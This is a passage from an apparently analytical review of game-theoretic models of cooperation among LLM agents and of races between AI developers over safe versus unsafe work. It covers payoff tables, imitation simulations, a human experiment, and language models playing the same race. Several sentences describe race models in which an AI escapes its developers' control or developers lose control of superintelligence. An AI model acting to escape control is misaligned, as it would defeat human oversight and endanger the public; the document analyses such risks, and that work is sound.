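Larger groups also weaken reciprocity. A player who stops contributing in response to one free-rider punishes the other 62 members as well, and one player's decision barely changes the number that the rest see.

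Third, larger groups differ less from one another. If half of the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will have only collective members, and their high payoffs will encourage others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of collective users.

The experiment changes all three at once. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 32 in groups of 64 would keep the return on a contribution at 0.50, so any remaining difference would have to come from the other two. A large population alone doesn't seem to destroy cooperation when agents play in pairs. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, with strategies that evolved as written prompts. Cooperation persisted over 100 generations, although its stability depended on the network.

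Telling agents to act collectively does not guarantee a good result either. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only 50% of the possible welfare when every strategy came from a collective prompt.

### When a larger population helps

Increasing the population can have the opposite effect to increasing the group size. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, with a different collective-risk game in which the models chose each move. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability p, they all lose everything.

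A player who gives a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player expects 40(1 − p), which is more than 20 when p is below one half. Yet four of the five models gave about 20 at every positive level of risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but not why four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when a contribution helps nobody. Most of them gave much less at zero risk once the prompt said that only their own final payoff mattered.

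Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always gave 2 per round. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so a group of five Geminis and one Qwen would raise only 118 and miss the target. At p = 0.9, each Gemini's expected payoff is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, and Qwen's is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2. If these six are the whole population, players that copy the highest earner would copy Qwen, although six Geminis would have earned 20 each.

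If 30 agents, one of them Qwen, are grouped at random, a Gemini agent has only a 5 in 29 chance of being in Qwen's group. Gemini agents therefore average about 17, while Qwen still gets 2.2. The same thing happened in the Cournot market, where harming rivals benefited a firm only if it compared itself with those rivals alone.

Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation among all five models, using payoffs from real mixed groups. In a population of six, Qwen was the most common model at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In a population of 30, Qwen was the most common at p = 0.1 and Gemini at p = 0.5 and 0.9. In the population of six at p = 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time. They would have reached it 76% of the time if the models had been equally common.

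### From a few attitudes to deployed agents

Simulations like these can show which of the available attitudes users would gain by copying, and whether a population has a tipping point. They can't predict how common each attitude will be among real users, who may also stay with a familiar product or find it hard to switch.

In the studies that used written strategies, selection also acts only on attitudes, such as aggression, rather than on individual strategies. An agent that copies an aggressive neighbour gets a random aggressive strategy, which may be much worse than the neighbour's own. In practice, a user might copy the best strategy itself, so one very effective aggressive strategy could spread even if most aggressive strategies did badly.

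More runs do not solve this problem. Zúñiga Bolívar's 500 runs all used the same 75 strategies for each combination of model and prompt, so they give precise results for those strategies but little evidence of what the model would write if asked again. The set of competitors also matters. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, removing one model could change which of the others came out ahead, and so could weakening selection.

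Agents that cooperate in long matches may not cooperate when they meet only once. *CoopEval*, a benchmark that compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas.

The tested models also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the models that Payne and Alloui-Cros tested are now several generations old, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released models stronger than any of their own tested in the 2026 studies. Willis and colleagues published their code so that others could test new models as they appeared, and Zúñiga Bolívar's study builds on it.

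## A model of AI developers choosing between safe and unsafe work

People often call the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by racing even though all would be better off if they all went slowly. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if disaster is unlikely enough.

In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. If neither builds it, both get 0. Otherwise, the first side to build it gains W and the other loses W, unless the builder loses control of the AI, in which case both lose D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives average payoffs for W = 10 and D = 90, with two values of p, the chance of losing control.

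| | p = 5%, other side pauses | p = 5%, other side builds | p = 20%, other side pauses | p = 20%, other side builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing earns | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Building earns | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At a 5% chance of disaster, building gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does best to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, so it is a stag hunt. Building alone is worthwhile if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so the game changes at p = W/(W + D), which is 10% here. This threshold would be 50% if disaster were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it were 99 times as bad.

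If one side is already building, the other faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it builds too, and building gives it a chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, and predicts an arms race. But in the LessWrong model, the risk cancels out only when the rival is building, because a side that builds while its rival has paused creates the risk itself.

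The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, and the post uses this to answer the argument that the US must race because a Chinese victory would be terrible. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a side needs to be that the other will pause before it does so itself. At p = 15%, it needs to be at least 63% sure if the harm from losing is 10, and at least 77% sure if the harm is 30.

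### Which assumptions decide the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also find that either game is possible, despite the title. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses only whether to accelerate development and compromise safety. The first country to develop AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c.

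A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that does. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(½ − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = ¼, the left side is 20. Both countries therefore accelerate if c is below 20 and face a stag hunt if it is above 20.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until then. The countries can sustain careful development by threatening to accelerate forever after a betrayal, provided that careful development benefits them more in the meantime and AGI is probably far off. If AGI is close, there may be no time to punish a betrayal.

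Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the conflict worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

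Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the game a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Like those who want the US to race, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. But they argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project, the AI might escape control, and even a controlled AI would give a few people enough power to end democracy.

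They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. But on their own premises, a state that holds back alone may not survive. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back. The game would still be a stag hunt, but verification would have to be much better.

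A state's beliefs about its rival can matter more than the danger of the technology. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. If the US regards both outcomes as equally bad, it builds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that such calculations leave out the harm racing does by making opponents more likely to race too.

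Companies can face the same problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

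| Source | Which game, or what happens | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | Stag hunt unless disaster is unlikely | If both sides pause, nobody builds and there is no risk |
| Abraham and colleagues | Either | AGI will arrive anyway, and accelerating adds a cost for both countries |
| Root | Prisoner's dilemma unless shared risks accumulate | Countries gain from sabotaging each other |
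| Katzke and Futerman | Stag hunt | Racing threatens a state's own survival |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms may race at a negative expected value | Firms can't escape a disaster by staying out |

The effect of extra competitors also depends on how the danger arises. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, disaster strikes if risky activity passes an unknown threshold. Having two competitors instead of one creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release products too early to be first, or too late because they are waiting to learn from their rivals' experience.

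These models can't show which game the developers are playing, because nobody has measured the payoffs. An essay in TIME lists some of the missing facts, including how much a slower pace would improve safety and how much one developer's precautions protect everyone else.

### Safe and unsafe developers in a short race

The models above work out what informed players would choose. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead ask which behaviour spreads when developers imitate one another. Two developers race over a series of rounds for a prize, B. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one skips them and moves at speed s, so with s = 1.5 it finishes in two thirds of the time. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they tie.

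A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. A developer that is unsafe only some of the time has a proportionally lower risk. Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which plays tit for tat, with safe work counting as cooperation.

In a short race, the prize is so large that the cost of precautions and the earnings during the race hardly matter. The table gives average payoffs per round, in units of B divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs.

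| | Against always safe | Against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe earns | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe earns | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Three thresholds follow from this table:

- Developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/s.
- Being safe is the best reply to a safe rival when 1/2 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(2s).
- Being safe is risk-dominant when 1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

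Han and colleagues use the thresholds 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s) to divide races into an "innovation zone", a "dilemma zone" and a "compliance zone". A third threshold, 1 − 1/(2s), splits the dilemma zone into two different games. These are the figures for s = 1.5.

| Setback risk p | Game | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe work always pays more, and developers earn most if all are unsafe | Innovation |
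| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt in which unsafe work is risk-dominant | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Stag hunt in which safe work is risk-dominant | Compliance |

Whatever the value of s, three quarters of the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma, where developers will be safe only if something changes their payoffs. In the rest, a developer would choose to be safe if it were sure enough that its rival would be too, so reliable inspections might be enough. It would need to be very sure, though, since at p = 0.7 safe work has the higher payoff only if more than 82% of rivals are safe.

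In simulations with 100 developers who imitate by the Fermi rule, unsafe developers dominated at p = 0.6, and safe and conditionally safe ones dominated at p = 0.9. Conditional safety did not change the thresholds. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival becomes unsafe in the second round, but by then it is behind and never catches up. Retaliation is less effective here than in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma because almost everything depends on who finishes first.

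### What counts as beneficial innovation

Han and colleagues warn that regulation in the innovation zone would lower welfare. With s = 1.5, this zone includes risks of disaster of up to one in three, which seems very high. Two assumptions explain the figure.

In this model, welfare means the developers' own average payoff. Han and colleagues also tried sharing the setback among the participants, which didn't change the thresholds for short races, but this still leaves out harm to the public. If each setback did nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer, society would be better off with all developers working safely whenever p exceeded 3.3%.

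The other assumption is that payoffs are averages per round, so finishing in two thirds of the time makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. This is reasonable if developers start another race straight away, as they might with a series of products. But AGI may be a single event. If B is a one-off prize that loses no value by arriving later, speed matters only for beating a rival. Developers then do better when all work safely than when all work unsafely, at any risk above zero, so the innovation zone disappears. Safe work becomes an equilibrium above p = 0.5 and risk-dominant above 0.67.

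### Long races

When the prize is very far off, developers care more about what they earn each round. The model divides each round's market between them in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing that round. Speed matters less than in a short race, and safe behaviour spreads more easily.

Han and colleagues find that conditional safety can spread even when developers would earn more if all were unsafe. In one of their examples, the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and s is 1.5. With no monitoring, developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe only when p is above 0.5, but conditional safety is risk-dominant when p is above 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, they suggest promoting risk-taking.

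This part of the result depends on a questionable formula. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one also works unsafely for nearly the whole race, yet the payoff table doesn't reduce its earnings to account for the risk of a setback. If it did, conditional safety would be risk-dominant only above 0.5, the same threshold above which all-safe becomes better, and there would be no excess caution to correct.

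Monitoring can produce the same mismatch without this problem. If unsafe developers have a 50% chance of being caught each round, always being safe is risk-dominant at any value of p. Yet when p is below one third, developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe, though this comparison again leaves out any harm to the public.

### More developers and unequal developers

Han and colleagues found that in a short race with more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears. A single unsafe developer can take the whole prize, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Each safe developer also has less to lose by switching to unsafe work, because its share of the prize is smaller. The calculation used for two developers gives these thresholds for s = 1.5.

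| Developers in the race | All-safe pays more than all-unsafe | Safe work is an equilibrium | Safe work is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p > 0.33 | p > 0.67 | p > 0.78 |
| 5 | p > 0.33 | p > 0.87 | p > 0.94 |
| 10 | p > 0.33 | p > 0.93 | p > 0.98 |

Strictly speaking, the compliance zone shrinks to almost nothing. Most of the added dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma, so with ten developers, trust alone could keep everyone safe in few races.

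Real developers also differ in their resources and rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to structured populations, where developers need not all face the same competitors. A large enough difference in speed can remove the dilemma. If one developer is twice as fast as its rival and unsafe work multiplies speed by 1.5, the slower one can't win even by being unsafe. The leader will win anyway, so it has a reason to be unsafe only if p is below 0.33, where unsafe work also maximises the developers' joint earnings. If the leader is only 1.2 times as fast, an unsafe rival can overtake it, and the pressure to be unsafe returns.

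### Sanctions, rewards and agreements

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can slow down unsafe ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Punishing also slows the punisher somewhat. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both developers, neither reaches the prize, and the unsafe developer's payoff against a safe one in the short-race table falls from s(1 − p) to about zero. Punishers are then risk-dominant whenever p > 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole dilemma zone.

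A population of punishers might not last, however. Safe developers that never punish could spread by chance, as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat players, and unsafe developers could then invade.

Sanctions can also reduce unsafe work in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and in some cases they prefer rewards, where safe developers give up some of their own speed to help other safe developers go faster. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes another option: developers may commit to being safe, and only those that break their commitment face sanctions. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone without over-regulation. But if the innovation zone appears only because the model ignores harm to the public, avoiding over-regulation is less of an advantage.

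Sharing the prize would reduce the incentive to cut corners without punishing anyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely. If the winner of a two-developer race had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, then with s = 1.5, safe work would become an equilibrium above p = 0.56 instead of 0.67, and risk-dominant above 0.67 instead of 0.78. An equal split would remove the dilemma zone, although it might also weaken the incentive to develop anything, an effect the model doesn't include.

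### A few planners are not a hundred imitators

The simulations have 100 developers who copy one another and occasionally switch strategy at random. In reality, only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and they can negotiate, make plans and anticipate how rivals will respond. In the part of the dilemma zone that is a stag hunt, these companies could agree to work safely and would have no reason to break the agreement, even though the model predicts that unsafe work will win in the long run.

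Even imitators might take a very long time to all become unsafe. With p = 0.7 and the prize and selection intensity that Han and colleagues used, a single unsafe developer has only about a 1 in 700 chance of taking over a population of 100 safe ones. The population would probably stay safe through hundreds of random experiments, and the rules of any real industry are likely to change before that many have happened.

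If a handful of developers imitate one another, though, unsafe work can spread more easily than among 100. Suppose there are five developers, each pair runs a race, and p is again 0.7. One developer becomes unsafe and earns 0.45 per race. Each safe developer earns 0.5 against the other three safe ones and nothing against the unsafe one, an average of 0.375. The unsafe developer has lowered its own payoff from 0.5 to 0.45, but it now earns the most, so the others copy it. The same spite led Cournot firms to the competitive outcome. With five imitators, safe work resists a lone unsafe developer only above p = 0.75, compared with 0.67 for two developers who choose best replies.

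Imitation also requires developers to see one another's results. They can watch rivals release many products, so they may well learn which tests they can skip. But they can't learn from a series of AGI races if the first one ends the competition, or if a disaster leaves nobody to imitate. Even in a series of races, rare disasters are hard to learn from. If each unsafe developer has a 2% risk of a setback, there is an 82% chance that ten of them will get through a race without one, and others may conclude that unsafe work is harmless. The model avoids this problem by giving imitators average payoffs that already include the risk.

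Other objections concern the race itself. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy advances, so going faster may speed up competitors as well. If so, the prize for finishing first is smaller than in the model. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better tools for making AI behave as intended. If safety work makes a product more useful, precautions don't always slow a developer down. Developers could still face a dilemma over precautions that customers can't see or don't value.

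### What developers' statements reveal about their payoffs

In 2026, leaders of several AI companies supported slowing down if their rivals did too, while their companies kept developing more powerful AI. A developer in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt would do both. Comments on the LessWrong post mention two other possibilities. In "Deadlock", both sides prefer racing to a joint pause, as in the innovation zone. In "Harmony", each side would pause regardless of what the other did.

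| Game | Wants everyone to slow down | Would slow down if sure its rival will | Would slow down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | No |
| Stag hunt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmony | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the statements are sincere, they rule out Deadlock, and continued racing counts against Harmony. The statements don't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because developers in either game would welcome a rule that binds everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggests in the UChicago Harris article that companies may support regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety, and not only out of public spirit.

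The statements may also be insincere. A company that expects no agreement loses little by supporting one, and a company in the lead might want a slowdown that preserves its advantage. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as letting inspectors in before its rivals do, would be better evidence. The most informative test would be whether a company slows down once it can verify that its rivals have, even if it faces no penalty for continuing, because it would do so in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

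The LessWrong post tries to infer the game from leaders' stated beliefs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, which would make the race a stag hunt if disaster were at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But a commenter points out that winning may be worth much more to a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, because they might think building it quickly would mean living almost forever instead of dying.

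Developers' actions may not reveal their real interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but this doesn't show that winning is in their interest.

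## People and language models playing an AI race

The race model in the previous section predicts what developers will do if they copy whoever earns more. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race for money.

Each participant ran a company that competed with another participant's for "technological supremacy". The instructions didn't mention AI. In every round, both participants simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Participants also earned points in each round.

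| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe earns | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe earns | 2.4 | 2.0 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player whose company had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only winners and tied players then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition, and it was multiplied by the player's share of unsafe choices. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

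### What each strategy earns

In any single round, an unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more than a safe one, and both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. These payoffs make the round a game of Deadlock, but the prize and the setback can change which game the players face.

Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and the race lasts nine rounds. Two safe players each earn 9 points during the race and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. An unsafe player with a safe rival earns 21.6 + 100 = 121.6 but may lose it all in a setback, so at a maximum risk of 10% the expected payoff is 0.9 × 121.6 = 109.4. Two unsafe players each earn 18 + 50 = 68 before accounting for the risk of a setback.

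| Maximum risk | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 | Unsafe always pays more |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 | Stag hunt in which unsafe is risk-dominant |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 | Stag hunt in which safe is risk-dominant |

At a maximum risk of 10%, the game is still Deadlock, but it is close to the 13% threshold above which two safe players would earn more than two unsafe ones. In the stag hunt at 60%, safe players earn more than unsafe ones only if more than 68% of their rivals are safe, while in the stag hunt at 90% the threshold is 3%.

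Being safe becomes the best reply to a safe rival when the maximum risk reaches 51.5%, and it becomes risk-dominant at 66%. The thresholds are almost the same, at 50% and 67%, in the version of the race model with a one-off prize.

The table leaves out the least risky way to beat a rival that is always safe, which is to be unsafe just once. That one choice puts a player half a step ahead for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this player would earn 110.4 points with a 10% chance of losing them, an expected payoff of 99.4. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can vary their choices.

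A player can also score more by losing on purpose. At 90%, two players who are always unsafe tie and expect 6.8 points each. If one of them makes a safe choice in the first round, that player finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps 16.6 points.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 people finished the experiment, each playing one race. From the second round on, they made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

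The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would be safer at 90% than at 60% and that unsafe choices would depend on how willing people were to gamble. To measure that willingness, they had each person choose one of six gambles before the race. The results supported neither prediction. The sample was too small to detect a slight effect, but even a ten-point drop in unsafe choices between 60% and 90% would be hard to reconcile with the data, which is surprising given how far apart the two tipping points are.

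The 10% condition provides weaker evidence. The researchers added it after seeing the first results, and 69% of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. People were significantly less safe at 10% in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for the link between partners' choices.

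The paper's main conclusions come from analyses that the researchers chose after these predictions failed. Three things were associated with unsafe choices:

- **The rival's last move.** If someone who had just been safe would otherwise be unsafe half the time, the main regression puts the figure at about 65% after an unsafe move by the rival. The type of model the researchers had originally planned to use, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, puts it at 57%, and there the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.
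- **Falling behind.** After both players had been safe, being one step behind instead of level raised the same 50% to about 57%. This was barely significant, and only when the regression also included the player's first choice. After an unsafe move of the player's own, the estimate pointed slightly the other way.
- **The first choice.** People who started with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to be unsafe later, but the association was only marginal in the fullest regression.

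The link with the rival's behaviour is the most convincing of the three, and it fits what people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is a strong title for the second result. The researchers also attribute this result to fear of falling behind, but it can be explained more simply by the rules. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback, so being unsafe earns an extra 1.4 points per round at no risk, and a player who understood the scoring would do the same without any fear.

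The experiment also cannot show that competition caused people to act unsafely, because everyone had a rival and the same prize to win. Testing this would require a comparison with people who develop a technology alone or compete for a smaller prize.

### Four strategies and very weak selection

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of 100 players who copy each other's strategies by the Fermi rule. Three of the four strategies come from the original race model: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. The fourth, like suspicious tit for tat, starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's previous move. They added this "aggressive opener" because many participants started unsafe and then responded to their rival.

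The aggressive opener starts with an unsafe move and then copies its rival, so it beats an always-safe player by half a step. A conditionally safe rival retaliates, and the two take turns being unsafe. The opener then wins by half a step if the race lasts an odd number of rounds, and ties otherwise. Averaged over all possible race lengths, the opener earns about 62 against a conditionally safe rival when the maximum risk is 60%, and about 47 when it is 90%. Two conditionally safe players earn 59 each, so aggressive openers can invade a conditionally safe population at 60% but not at 90%.

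Each strategy's success therefore depends on the risk. With a selection intensity of β = 2, players who are always unsafe dominate at 10% risk, aggressive openers at 60% and conditionally safe players at 90%. When two aggressive openers play each other, both stay unsafe throughout because each keeps copying the other's unsafe moves. The population is therefore almost entirely unsafe at 10% and 60% risk, and almost entirely safe at 90%.

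People's choices changed much less, so the researchers looked for settings that fit them better. They raised the mutation probability from 2% to 5% and found that the best fit had a β of only 0.01. At β = 2, a player almost always copies someone who earned five points more. At β = 0.01, a player copies someone who earned 50 points more 62% of the time, and someone who earned 50 points less 38% of the time.

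This fit is less impressive than it looks. With no selection, the four strategies would be equally common on average, so half of all choices would be unsafe. Weakening selection therefore moves the prediction in every condition towards 50%, and people's rates were close to that, between 56% and 64%.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, make the same criticism of a model of bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Selection favours very low offers, but people in experiments offer much more. By weakening selection, a modeller can produce any average offer between nothing and half of the money. They describe selection intensity as a "slider" between the middle of the available strategies and the outcome that selection favours. Matching the average offer by adjusting selection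 intensity provides little evidence about selection, and in their simulations it made other predictions worse, such as how much offers vary within a population.

A harder test of the race model would be to predict more than the average, such as how often people respond to a rival's unsafe move or how their choices change when they are behind. None of the model's four strategies depends on a player's position in the race.

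### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race under the same rules, choosing their moves round by round. Each of seven models played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each risk level. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. The share for people was 56%, and the closest model was GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

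The next table compares several of the language models with people and with the four-strategy model at β = 2. The figures cover whole races, except those for people, which start from the second round.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-strategy model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
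| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, but more gradually than the four-strategy model predicts. Neither OpenAI model became consistently safer.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was unsafe in almost every round at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it was almost always safe at 60% too. This is the best policy for two copies that must make the same choices, since they would earn 61.2 each by being unsafe at 10%, but at the higher risks they would do better by being safe and earning 59 each. The result doesn't show that Claude reasoned this way, or that it would do the same against a different model.

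An average also doesn't show how varied a group's behaviour is. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar sequences of choices and relative positions from the first five rounds of each race. It found eleven patterns, all of which appeared among the people, and left 13% of the sequences unsorted. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with more than half of its sequences fitting no pattern.

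Two features of the comparison exaggerate this contrast. There were 340 people but only 60 sequences from each model, so people had more chances to produce a rare pattern. People also played against strangers who behaved differently from them, whereas each model played only against itself. Pairing different models would show how much of their narrow range of behavior comes from the models themselves.

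Similar evidence comes from a game in which players guess a number and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess wins. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that each model's guesses cluster at one or two numbers, while people's are spread out. Pooling results from differently specified agents raised a measure of this spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Researchers who want a varied population may therefore do better to mix models and prompts than to run one model many times.

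The models also seemed to respond to different information. Pham and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict each group's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the classifier's reliance for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier for GPT-5-nano relied most on the gap between the two companies, and those for two of the Gemini models relied most on the maximum risk. These figures describe the classifiers, not the players' reasoning, and the classifier for people was only slightly better than guessing.

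### Can a model follow the race?

A language model can produce a plausible series of choices without keeping track of the game. To check for this, Pham and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 41 questions about the race in several versions and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
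| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could state the rules but often couldn't apply them. It might correctly state that an unsafe choice is worth 1.5 steps and still miscalculate its own position after making one. If it then made a safe choice, that would be little evidence of how it weighed speed against risk.

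Qwen's choices also depended on details that should not have mattered. In a version of the race where the two options were called P and Q, the researchers told eight stories about what the players were doing. When P was the safe option, six of the stories changed how often Qwen chose the unsafe one compared with a plain description of the game, in one case by 34 percentage points. None did when Q was the safe option. With the story about technology, Qwen never chose the unsafe option at any of the three risk levels.

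Telling Qwen the consequences of each choice did not make it play better. Its average payoff stayed at about 42 points. It made unsafe choices 52% of the time without this information and 61% with it, but these estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the rates differ.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is older than the seven models in the main comparison and was not one of them. Its mistakes show that a language model can pass a test of the rules and still lose track of the race, but they do not show that Claude Opus 5 or the Gemini models did so. The seven models would need to take the same test before anyone could read their choices as decisions about risk.

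### Why play differed from the evolutionary prediction

The four-strategy model's predictions of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% describe a population in which players have compared payoffs and copied one another many times. The participants played one race each and never saw how anyone outside their own pair had done. The language models also did not change strategy in response to payoffs from earlier races. So neither study tests whether imitation would lead a population to the predicted outcome.

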